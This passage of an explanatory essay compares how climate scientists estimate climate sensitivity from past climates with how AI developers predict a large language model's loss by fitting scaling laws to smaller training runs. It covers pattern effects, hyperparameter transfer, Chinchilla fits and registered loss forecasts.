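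The answer also depends on what counts as a forcing. Ice sheets grow and shrink as the climate changes, so in the long run they are a feedback. Researchers treat them as a forcing here because climate sensitivity is usually defined as the response over roughly 150 years with ice sheets fixed. Dust is harder to classify. Leaving it out of the forcing raises Tierney and colleagues' estimate from 3.4 to 3.8°C. James Hansen's group, which forecast the cooling after Pinatubo, also left it out and used a lower estimate of ice age temperatures, arriving at 4.8°C in *Global Warming in the Pipeline* (2023).

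### Why the pattern of cooling matters

The calculation so far assumes that λ, the extra energy the planet sheds per degree of warming, is the same in an ice age as under doubled carbon dioxide. One reason to doubt this is that feedbacks may change with the planet's temperature. The model used by Tierney and colleagues had a sensitivity of 3.6°C when they doubled carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level, but only 2.8°C when they doubled it from its ice-age level.

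Another reason is that λ depends on where the ocean warms or cools. In the western tropical Pacific, warm water makes air rise high into the atmosphere, and extra warmth there helps the planet lose energy efficiently. In cooler regions covered by low cloud, warming the sea tends to thin the cloud and let in more sunlight, which adds to the warming. Cooling has the reverse effect. Two climates with the same average temperature change can therefore have different values of λ. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect.

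The ice sheets made this difference large. The North American ice sheet altered the winds and strongly cooled the North Pacific and North Atlantic, where low clouds increased and reflected more sunlight. Carbon dioxide alone is not expected to concentrate its effect in those oceans, so the planet cooled more per watt of forcing during the ice age than a simple comparison with doubled carbon dioxide would suggest.

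In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024), Cooper, Armour and colleagues measured the difference with five atmosphere models. They set the sea temperatures and sea ice to a pre-industrial pattern, then to an ice-age pattern, then to the pattern that other models simulate for doubled carbon dioxide. They kept everything else the same, so any change in the energy leaving the planet came from the sea surface. In all five models, the planet shed more energy per degree with the doubled carbon dioxide pattern than with the ice-age pattern. The result also held for the best estimate of each of four ice-age reconstructions. Taking the spread into account, the researchers put the difference at 0.37 ± 0.23 watts per square metre per degree.

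A rough calculation shows how this affects climate sensitivity. Cooper and colleagues took 6.15 watts as the ice-age forcing from everything except carbon dioxide, including changes in vegetation, which Tierney and colleagues had left out. The fall in carbon dioxide adds about 2.3, for a total of 8.5. Dividing by 6°C of cooling gives a λ of about 1.4. An earlier assessment had assumed that a colder planet is less sensitive, so it subtracted about 0.3 to get a modern value of 1.1. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 4 watts, and dividing that by 1.1 gives a sensitivity of 3.6°C. Adding 0.37 to the ice-age λ instead gives a modern value of about 1.8 and a sensitivity of 2.2°C. In the full calculation, which also adjusts for the 150-year timescale, the most likely sensitivity from ice-age evidence alone fell from 3.3 to 2.0°C.

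The correction is larger than the effect of moving the cooling from one end of Tierney and colleagues' range to the other. It also depends on how models treat clouds, the part of climate models that scientists trust least, but Cooper and colleagues chose models whose full versions have sensitivities from 2.95 to 5.54°C, so they covered a wide range of cloud behaviour. One extreme version of one reconstruction gave a correction in the opposite direction, but that version had parts of the Southern Ocean warming during the ice age, which the proxies make unlikely.

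### The model whose ice age was too cold

An ice age can also test a climate model under conditions far from those its developers used to adjust it. Version 2 of the Community Earth System Model (CESM2), which the US National Center for Atmospheric Research developed with other institutions, failed this test. A 2020 conference abstract, *Constraining the climate sensitivity in CESM2 through simulation of the Last Glacial Maximum*, gives the model's sensitivity as 5.3°C, compared with between 3 and 4°C for its two predecessors. Other models of the same generation ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, a wider spread than before. It was unclear whether the higher sensitivities reflected real cloud behavior.

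The warming since 1850 could not easily show whether a model is too sensitive to greenhouse gases, because aerosols have offset some of the warming from those gases and nobody knows exactly how much. An overly sensitive model can still match the temperature record if its aerosols also cool the planet too much. The last ice age offers a better test because its forcing was several times larger and industrial pollution played no part in it.

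In *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model Version 2*, Zhu and colleagues (2021) ran CESM2 with the greenhouse gases and ice sheets of the Last Glacial Maximum. The simulated planet cooled by more than 11°C, nearly twice the 6.1°C that Tierney and colleagues had reconstructed and well beyond the coldest earlier estimates. Zhu and colleagues traced the excess cooling to a strong cloud feedback. They concluded that CESM2's sensitivity was incompatible with the ice age climate, and that CESM2 and similarly sensitive models probably project too much future warming.

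To find the fault, they swapped different versions of the cloud scheme into the model, according to a 2021 preprint of their next paper. The problem lay in new code for the formation of ice crystals and other small-scale processes in clouds. In the finished paper, *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2*, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022) removed an inappropriate cap on the number of ice crystals and made the model update these cloud processes more often. The repaired version, PaleoCalibr, simulated both the ice age and the modern climate realistically, and its sensitivity was 3.9°C. Its clouds also responded 20% less strongly to aerosols than CESM2's did, according to the preprint.

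Zhu and colleagues found a specific fault in the model and had physical and numerical reasons to fix it, so they did more than lower its sensitivity until the ice age looked right. But because they used the Last Glacial Maximum to find the fault, PaleoCalibr's realistic ice age is no longer independent evidence that the model is right. A fresh test would need a different past climate.

### Combining three kinds of evidence

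No single source of evidence pins down climate sensitivity, so researchers combine several. For decades the standard range was 1.5 to 4.5°C. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Sherwood, Webb and colleagues brought together three kinds of evidence. They used what scientists know about individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and past climates both colder and warmer than today's. For each one, they asked how probable the evidence would be if the sensitivity were 2°C, 3°C, 4°C and so on. They then multiplied these probabilities together:

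final probability of *S* ∝ prior × feedbacks × recent warming × past climates

Here *S* is a possible value of the sensitivity, and the prior is the weight that value gets before anyone considers the evidence. Multiplication gives more weight to values that fit all three kinds of evidence.

Suppose, for example, that three independent sources each give an estimate for λ of 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.45. With a forcing of 4 watts, each gives a two-thirds range for sensitivity of about 2.3 to 4.7°C. Combining them reduces the standard deviation to 0.26 and narrows the range to 2.6–3.8°C. The upper end is still further from the central estimate than the lower end because sensitivity is 4 divided by λ, so lowering λ changes sensitivity more than raising it by the same amount.

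The recent temperature record is weak evidence against high climate sensitivity. The western Pacific has warmed more than the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, a pattern that makes the planet shed energy efficiently. Scientists expect the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean to warm faster eventually, so feedbacks may amplify warming more in the future than they have recently. Cooper and colleagues explain that this is why evidence from the ice age has become one of the main reasons to doubt very high sensitivities.

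Sherwood's team estimated a two-thirds probability that the value lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C, a range less than half as wide as the traditional one. The IPCC drew on their work for its 2021 assessment but chose a slightly wider range. Correcting the ice-age evidence for the pattern effect later lowered the upper end.

| Assessment | Best estimate (°C) | Two-thirds range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
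| IPCC, 2013 | None given | 1.5–4.5 | Not given |
| Sherwood's team, 2020 | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3.0 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.0–5.0 |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2024 | 2.9 | 2.4–3.5 | 2.1–4.1 |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2026 | 2.8 | 2.4–3.4 | 2.1–4.0 |

The last row comes from *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same correction to the Pliocene. In the warm period studied, about 3 million years ago, the air held nearly as much carbon dioxide as it does now. New reconstructions put the planet at that time about 4°C warmer than before industrialisation, rather than 3°C, and one of them had suggested a sensitivity of 4.8°C.

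But the Pliocene also had smaller ice sheets, more northern vegetation and different coastlines. These differences warmed the North Atlantic and Southern Ocean in particular, which reduced the low clouds there and amplified the warming. In the researchers' October 2025 draft, the Pliocene evidence alone gave a most likely sensitivity of 3.7°C with the new temperature and forcing estimates, and 2.7°C after correcting for this pattern of warming.

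In the draft, the central forecast for 2081–2100 under a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario falls from 2.7 to 2.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and the top of the 90% range falls from 3.5 to 3.2°C. These forecasts assume that the ice sheets survive the century. If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, the Southern Ocean could warm in a more Pliocene-like pattern and set off some of the same feedbacks.

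The revisions of 2024 and 2026 therefore lowered the top of the range without moving the middle much, and most of the change came in 2024. The new range is still less secure than its width suggests. Much the same group of researchers made both revisions, using the same five models of the atmosphere. They allowed for this by treating their ice-age and Pliocene corrections as partly correlated, but an error shared by all five models would affect both corrections. The choice of prior also matters. The last row of the table uses a prior that gives equal weight to equal steps in λ. Giving equal weight to equal steps in sensitivity instead raises the top of the 90% range from 4.0 to 4.6°C.

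### Few cases, and none as fast

The combined estimates rely mainly on two past climates, the Last Glacial Maximum and the Pliocene. Outside a model, nobody can repeat either climate or remove the ice sheets to isolate the effect of carbon dioxide.

Past climates are also hard to date precisely. Tierney and colleagues used radiocarbon, which works for only about the past 50,000 years, and they still averaged conditions over 4,000 years. The warm part of the Pliocene covers some 300,000 years, during which the Earth's orbit and greenhouse gas levels varied. Cooper and colleagues tested a version of the reconstruction that used data from only one short warm interval within that period, and the pattern effect remained. But the Southern Ocean has few Pliocene measurements, which accounts for much of the uncertainty in their correction.

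Past climates are also better evidence of how far the planet eventually warms than of how quickly. The Earth took roughly 10,000 years to warm by 6°C after the ice age, an average of 0.06°C per century. Human activity is now warming it by 0.27°C per decade, about 45 times as fast. Some periods after the ice age warmed faster than that average, but researchers have found no close match for today's pace. About 56 million years ago, a large release of carbon warmed the planet by several degrees. Zeebe, Ridgwell and Zachos estimated in *Anthropogenic carbon release rate unprecedented during the past 66 million years* (2016) that the carbon entered the air over at least 4,000 years, at about a tenth of the present rate.

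## How is a large model's loss predicted from small ones?

To predict a large model's loss, AI developers train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the large model's compute. They can train as many small models as their budget allows, whereas climate scientists can't add to their few past climates. Small runs take little compute because compute grows with the square of model size when the training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

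The simplest curve relates loss to compute alone. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this form:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

Here *C* is the training compute and *L* is the final loss. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, which more compute does not lower. The rest, *aC*^*b*, is the excess loss. The constant *a* sets its scale, and *b*, a negative number, determines how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. If *b* is −0.15, ten times the compute cuts the excess loss by about 29%, and halving it takes about 100 times the compute. OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

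### Carrying settings to larger models

Before training any of these models, developers have to settle on a training recipe, so that the models differ in size and little else. They can't keep every hyperparameter the same, because the best values for some depend on model size. The main example is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, the loss can rise sharply. Extensive tuning isn't feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's, according to OpenAI's report, so developers have to work out the large model's settings from smaller models.

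*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows that settings copied unchanged from a small model can fail in a large one. When the researchers widened a small image-recognition network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The narrowest network's best rate gave very poor results in the widest one, or made training fail. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had the same problem.

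Each unit adds up signals from every unit in the layer before. When training starts, the weights are random, so the signals partly cancel and the sum of *n* signals grows only as √*n*. A training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so its effects add up in proportion to *n*. In a network 32 times as wide, the same small change to every weight can alter a unit's output 32 times as much.

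Yang and colleagues' solution is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, a set of rules for adjusting settings as a network widens. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, μP divides the inner layers' learning rate by the factor by which the width grows, here 32. It also starts the output layer with smaller random weights. Each training step then changes the network's behaviour by about the same amount at any width, so developers can tune one base learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a larger one. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the larger model's pre-training.

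Besides widening a model, developers add layers, train for longer and use larger batches, meaning more text per training step. Yang and colleagues had experimental evidence that settings transfer across these changes, but a theoretical justification only for width. Their method doesn't transfer weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters during training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the transferred learning rate works mainly early in training unless developers adjust weight decay too. Researchers disagree about whether settings carry over to deeper networks, according to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026).

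Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple extended the rules to cover depth, batch size and training length in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025). They found that the best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of training steps, so a run four times as long needed half the rate. They tuned each type of component separately in a model with 50 million parameters, then used those settings, without further tuning, for a run with about 420 times the compute. A model with one shared group of settings needed 2.3 times as much training to do equally well at the small size, but only about 1.3 times as much at the large size. Separate tuning still helped the large model, but by less than it had helped the small one.

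Delphi, an openly released family of models from the Marin project, uses rules of the same kind. Its marin-community model card describes a training algorithm that holds each weight matrix at its original overall size, which removes the need for weight decay. As training gets longer, the recipe multiplies the learning rate by

(*T*₀ / *T*)^0.3

where *T* is the number of training tokens and *T*₀ is a reference length of 2.5 billion. The largest Delphi model trained on 600 billion tokens, so this correction reduced its learning rate to about a fifth of the reference value. With the batch size unchanged, the Apple group's square-root rule would reduce it to about a fifteenth. The two groups used different training algorithms, so both rules may be right for their own recipes, but developers can't safely borrow a rule from one recipe for another.

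Some researchers fit a separate scaling law for each setting instead of deriving such rules from theory. In the blog post *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, Lingle tries a grid of learning rates and batch sizes for each combination of model size and training length, and records the best pair. He then fits power laws to show how the best values change with parameters and tokens. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* fits a similar law for how the best learning rate changes with training length. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that the best weight decay rises in proportion to batch size when parameters and tokens stay fixed.

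A fitted rule for the learning rate is also an extrapolation, so it could be wrong at a large size, as a loss curve could. Lourie and colleagues suggest that several quite different methods work reasonably well because larger models are less sensitive to tuning.

### Splitting compute between size and data

With the recipe fixed, developers choose several compute budgets and look for the best use of each. A budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with a billion parameters on a billion tokens. A model that is too small can't capture enough of the patterns in the text, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text.

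Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide compute between model size and training data (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). In one of their three methods, they chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and trained models of many sizes at each. Within each budget, loss fell and then rose as model size increased, so they fitted a parabola and took its lowest point as the best size. The best number of parameters grew as *C*^0.49 and the best number of tokens as *C*^0.51, where *C* is compute. Ten times the compute therefore required about three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens.

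The split matters for predicting loss because the curve *L*(*C*) should pass through the lowest achievable loss at each compute budget. If the small models have a good split and the larger ones a poor split, the fitted curve will mix the effect of the split with the effect of compute.

Each point also needs to come from a finished run. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and much of the improvement comes near the end, so a model halfway through a long run has a higher loss than one that was meant to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance was clearly worse when they set the learning rate to decline over a period more than 25% longer than the run.

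A parabola only approximates the valley's shape, so its lowest point may miss the true best size. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of estimating scaling laws, cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases from this approximation.

### Fitting the curve

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that treats model size and data separately:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

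*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, like *c* in the simpler curve. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited amount of text. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and the positive exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

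The researchers estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406.4, *B* at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. These values give the following losses for two DeepMind models that used about the same compute:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | *E* | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

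Gopher was so large that adding parameters could barely have improved it, but training it on more text could have improved it a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to check this conclusion, and it beat Gopher on nearly all their tests.

The formula for *L*(*N*, *D*) leads back to the simpler one. Substitute *D* = *C*/6*N*, find the value of *N* that gives the lowest loss for each *C*, and both excess terms shrink at the same rate:

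excess loss ∝ *C*^(−αβ/(α+β))

With DeepMind's values, the exponent is −0.15. This is *b* in the curve for compute alone.

A computer finds the five constants by searching for the values that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of predicted and measured loss, using an error measure that limits the influence of outliers. They ran the search from many starting points because a single run can end with a poor fit.

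*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from DeepMind's plots and found that the published constants fitted it badly. DeepMind's search had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had made the predictions worse. The stated uncertainty was also far too small, since ranges that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500. The figures in the table above are therefore illustrations, not precise predictions. The corrected fit agreed with DeepMind's other two methods, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the advice to increase parameters and data together.

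Theory somewhat supports the shape of the curve but doesn't supply its constants. Hoffmann and colleagues cite mathematical results that suggest exponents of about one half for simplified cases, well above the 0.34 and 0.28 they measured. Developers have to refit the exponents when they change the training recipe.

### Testing before extrapolating

A curve with several adjustable constants can fit the runs used to make it and still predict badly. Developers therefore leave some runs, ideally the largest, out of the fit and check whether the curve predicts them. Lourie and colleagues fitted their curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 to 134 million to check their choices, and saved models with 268 million for the final test. The Delphi team held out runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs and repeated them with different random seeds. The team recorded its forecast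 for the largest run in advance. That run used about 300 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) also recommends checking the errors for a trend. If each larger run lies further above the curve than the last, loss is falling more slowly than the curve predicts, and the forecast loss for the final model will be too low.

Researchers also use held-out runs to decide how to fit the formula. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave outliers more influence, the fitted formula matched the smallest runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

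### How a small error grows

An invented example shows why a good fit to small models can still give a poor forecast. Suppose the true relationship is

*L* = 1.7 + 1.5*x*^(−0.15)

where *x* is compute in multiples of the smallest pilot run. Pilot runs at *x* = 1, 10 and 100 give losses of 3.200, 2.762 and 2.452.

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.438 and the next lowers it by 0.310, which is 0.708 times as much. If every further tenfold increase brings 0.708 times the improvement of the one before, all the remaining improvements add up to

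0.310 × 0.708 ÷ (1 − 0.708) = 0.752

The floor is therefore 2.452 − 0.752 = 1.700, which is correct.

If an unlucky random seed raised the middle loss by 0.01, to 2.772, the improvements would become 0.428 and 0.320, and the ratio between them would rise to 0.748. The improvements would then seem to shrink more slowly, so the remaining ones would add up to 0.95 and the estimated floor would fall to about 1.50. An error of 0.01 in the other direction would raise the estimated floor to about 1.84.

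| Compute (*x*) | True loss | Forecast if the middle loss is 0.01 too high | Forecast if it is 0.01 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.232 | 2.212 | 2.251 |
| 10,000 | 2.077 | 2.033 | 2.116 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.889 | 1.799 | 1.965 |
| Unlimited | 1.700 | 1.502 | 1.843 |

If the middle loss is too high, the forecast is too low by about 0.02 at *x* = 1,000 and by about 0.09 at *x* = 1,000,000. The extrapolation factor in the second case is 10,000, and it was at least that large in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. With an error of 0.09, the model would need about 70 times as much compute to reach the forecast loss.

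Nearly all of the error comes from estimating the floor. If the developers already knew that the floor was 1.7 and had to estimate only *a* and *b*, the same mistake in the middle run would change the forecast at *x* = 1,000,000 by less than 0.001. A mistake of 0.01 in the largest pilot run would change the forecast more, but still by less than 0.01.

Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in real models. They fitted curves to several independent samples of 128 runs each, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves were close together near the data but spread apart at larger sizes, because the estimates of the floor varied widely. As compute grows, the excess loss shrinks and the floor makes up more of the prediction, so a distant forecast depends mostly on the floor, which the small runs measure worst.

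This uncertainty can change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network within a steady range. When they estimated a separate floor for each design, the older one eventually overtook the newer one in extrapolations beyond the tested sizes. When they assumed a shared floor, the newer one stayed ahead. They preferred the newer design because it was easier to tune and did better near the tested sizes, where the curves were most reliable.

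*Ambiguous Fits* describes the wider problem as the Rashomon effect, a statistical term for many different models fitting the same data about equally well. The exponent, which sets the rate of improvement, is uncertain too. Zhao and Ren show that even with a fixed floor, this uncertainty makes a forecast less certain the further it extrapolates. An exponent that is wrong by 0.01 changes the predicted excess loss by about 2% at ten times the compute and by about 10% at 10,000 times.

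A better formula doesn't always make far extrapolation much more accurate. *Skaling* (2026) tests the *L*(*N*, *D*) formula on an existing collection of training runs and finds errors about three times as large in far extrapolation as within the fitted range. The paper's revised formula nearly halves the errors within the range but reduces the far-extrapolation errors by only about 6%. But in another test on the same collection, it reduces the far-extrapolation errors by more than 80%.

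Repeating the pilot runs reduces random error, and adding a larger one shortens the extrapolation to the target. In the invented example, a fourth pilot run at *x* = 1,000 would help a lot, but it would take nine times as much compute as the other three combined. Lourie and colleagues say that estimates of the floor don't become reliable until the loss starts to level off, and small models may be far from that point.

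### What the curve takes for granted

All these calculations assume that the large model continues the same series as the small ones. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, explains that the models in a fit typically share an architecture and a training distribution and differ only in parameter count and amount of training. A new architecture or training algorithm can change how quickly the loss falls. Poor tuning at only some sizes can too, even if the written recipe stays the same.

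The data must stay the same as well. The floor depends on how predictable the text is, so a curve fitted to web pages won't give the loss on computer code. Some results do carry over, though. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their experiments on a different collection of web text and on code, the best split between parameters and tokens changed with compute in nearly the same way. But their models saw almost all of their text only once. The formula for *L*(*N*, *D*) always predicts that a larger model will do better on a fixed amount of text, whereas a real model trained many times on a small collection can memorise it and get worse on new text. Beam's developers avoided this mismatch by training their small models on repeated text too.

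The trend can bend even when the recipe and data stay the same. Zhao and Ren describe a power law as the middle part of a longer curve. A model with very little data can only guess from overall word frequencies, and one with a great deal approaches the loss floor. Climate modellers face a similar difficulty when they fit a straight line to a warming simulation and the planet's feedbacks change partway through. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, the relationship between compute and the best model size curved slightly, so the smallest models gave different projections from larger ones. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at intermediate scales to show whether the curve continued to bend.

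## How close have predictions of loss come?

The best test of a fitted curve is to record a forecast, train the large model and compare its loss with the forecast. OpenAI published the best-known example in 2023.

### GPT-4

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss by extrapolating from smaller models. It used none of the run's partial results, which would have made the prediction easier. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code base, which it had kept out of the training data, and reported that the extrapolation had predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

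Outsiders can't check how accurately OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss. OpenAI's report has a plot in which GPT-4 lies on the fitted curve, but it gives no figure for the error. The plot shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The report also doesn't state whether OpenAI tried other curves or had made earlier forecasts that failed.

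The result also covers only computer code, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could have predicted GPT-4's loss on books or web pages equally well. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its recipe was regular enough to extrapolate once by a factor of at least 10,000, but nobody outside the company can tell how often the method works.

Other companies also train model ladders. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, gives far more detail about its ladder than OpenAI did. It lists eight sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters (those used on each token), and gives the form of the fitted curve. But Microsoft AI used the curve to compare designs, and its description of the ladder doesn't check a forecast of the final model's loss against the actual loss.

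Such a forecast would have needed an extra step, because a curve fitted to the architecture experiments would not directly predict the loss of the final base model, MAI-Base-1. Most of the experiments used 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, whereas MAI-Base-1 trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main phase, or about 860 per active parameter.

### Marin's registered forecasts

The largest Delphi model from Marin, an open project, has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, using about 10²³ FLOPs. *About Delphi* reports that Marin's registered forecast, which extrapolated by a factor of about 300, came within 0.2% of the model's final loss.

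Marin's extrapolation is much shorter than OpenAI's, but it is better evidence because other people can examine it. Marin has released the models, the recipe, the data behind its plots and the programs that rebuild the training text. A sceptic can refit the curve with fewer runs or a different error measure and check whether the forecast is still accurate.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* offers a similar exercise for midtraining, a later stage in which developers continue training on selected text. When readers remove the largest of the small runs, the predictions for held-out runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs get worse, and if they remove more, the fit breaks down.

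An earlier Marin model shows how a large run can stop being a fair test of a forecast. The team built a model with 32 billion parameters by scaling up a recipe that had worked well at 8 billion. According to Marin's retrospective, most of the recipe transferred, but the loss became unstable after 70,000 to 80,000 training steps, and the team had to change the recipe to fix it. The team had planned from the start to make adjustments during training, which is a sensible way to rescue an expensive model. However, a forecast based on the original recipe no longer applies once the recipe has changed. Delphi's recipe instead maps each compute budget to a model configuration, which leaves the developers fewer decisions at the largest size.

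Marin also registered a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion on each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gave the forecast loss as 2.252. By the 6*ND* formula, 1e23 FLOPs is enough to train the model on about a trillion tokens. According to a summary published with Liang's post, the run's loss was lower than forecast.

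A loss below the forecast is good news about the model, but it is still a forecasting error. If the loss had come out at 2.20, the forecast would have missed by more than 2%, over ten times Delphi's margin. A company that relied on such a forecast might have bought more compute than it needed, or cancelled a run that was worth doing. A team can also beat its forecasts regularly by registering cautious ones, so the size of the miss matters whether the loss is above or below the forecast.

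### Five forecasts in particle physics

Physicists have tried the same method on jets, the narrow sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. They want to know what each jet came from. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers to sort simulated jets into 210 classes. The loss works like a language model's, with the correct class in place of the next token.

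The researchers fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for *L*(*N*, *D*) to 136 combinations of model size and compute, none above 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. They then trained five larger models. In the table, a negative error means the forecast was too low.

| Parameters | Extrapolation factor | Forecast loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
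| 67 million | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

All five forecasts were within 1% of the measured loss, and the average error was 0.26%. The five measured losses are so close together that a guess of 0.77 for every model would have been within about 2%, but nobody could have known in advance to guess 0.77. According to the fitted formula, the best of the small runs should have reached only about 0.84, so the forecasts were right that loss would fall substantially.

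The five results are also not fully independent. Each large model trained on about 3 billion jets, so the formula's data term was roughly 0.73 for all of them and was tested at a single dataset size. Only the model-size term changed, and it was much smaller, falling from about 0.047 to 0.023.

The evidence on the size term is mixed. Loss fell by 0.0123 between the 35-million-parameter model and the 397-million-parameter one, less than the 0.0165 the formula predicted, which suggests that the formula overstates the benefit of larger models. Between the 16-million-parameter model and the 397-million-parameter one, loss fell by 0.0276, more than the predicted 0.0240, which suggests that the formula understates the benefit. The size exponent was also poorly estimated from the small runs, with a range of 0.14 to 0.29.

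The large runs also used bigger batches than the small ones (16,384 jets instead of 512) and went through the collection about 2.8 times, whereas no small run went through it even once. The forecasts held despite these changes, which is encouraging. However, the researchers measured loss on the training jets, and fresh jets would have made a cleaner test. In the small runs every jet was new to the model, but by the end of a large run the model had already seen most of them, which may have lowered its loss slightly.

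### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Extrapolation factor | When the developers made it | Error in loss | Runs at the target size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | At least 10,000 | Early in training; published afterwards | Not published | One |
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters | About 300 | Registered in advance | Within 0.2% | Number not given |
| Marin's mixture-of-experts model | – | Registered in advance | Better than forecast | One |
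| Five particle-physics models | 5 to 113 | Before training, by the researchers' account | 0.02 to 0.66% | One at each size |

None of these is a purely retrospective fit, in which researchers draw a curve through all their results and report how close it comes. Such a fit can look excellent because the largest models helped to determine the curve. Uslu and colleagues point out that earlier scaling laws for jets were all retrospective fits.

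### How much a 0.2% error matters

A percentage of the total loss is a poor measure of a prediction's accuracy, because much of that loss may be irreducible. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. An error of 0.2% is then 0.004, or 1.3% of the 0.3 that further scaling could still remove.

It helps to convert the error into compute. Microsoft AI does this when it compares designs. It fits a curve *f* to a baseline ladder, works out how much compute the baseline would need to match a new design's loss *L*′, and divides by the compute *C*′ that the new design used:

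efficiency gain = *f*⁻¹(*L*′) / *C*′

A gain of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30% more compute to do as well. The same calculation works for a forecast. If a model does worse than forecast, the curve shows how much more compute it would have needed to reach the forecast loss.

The invented curve used earlier, *L* = 1.7 + 1.5*x*^(−0.15), shows how the answer changes with scale. In each row, the model's loss is 0.2% higher than the curve predicts.

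| Compute (*x*) | Forecast loss | Error of 0.2% | Error as a share of excess loss | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.452 | 0.0049 | 0.7% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 2.077 | 0.0042 | 1.1% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.889 | 0.0038 | 2.0% | 14% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.795 | 0.0036 | 3.8% | 28% |

As a model's loss approaches the lowest value it can reach, the same percentage error in predicted loss corresponds to a larger difference in compute. A method that is consistently off by 0.2% therefore becomes less useful as models grow.

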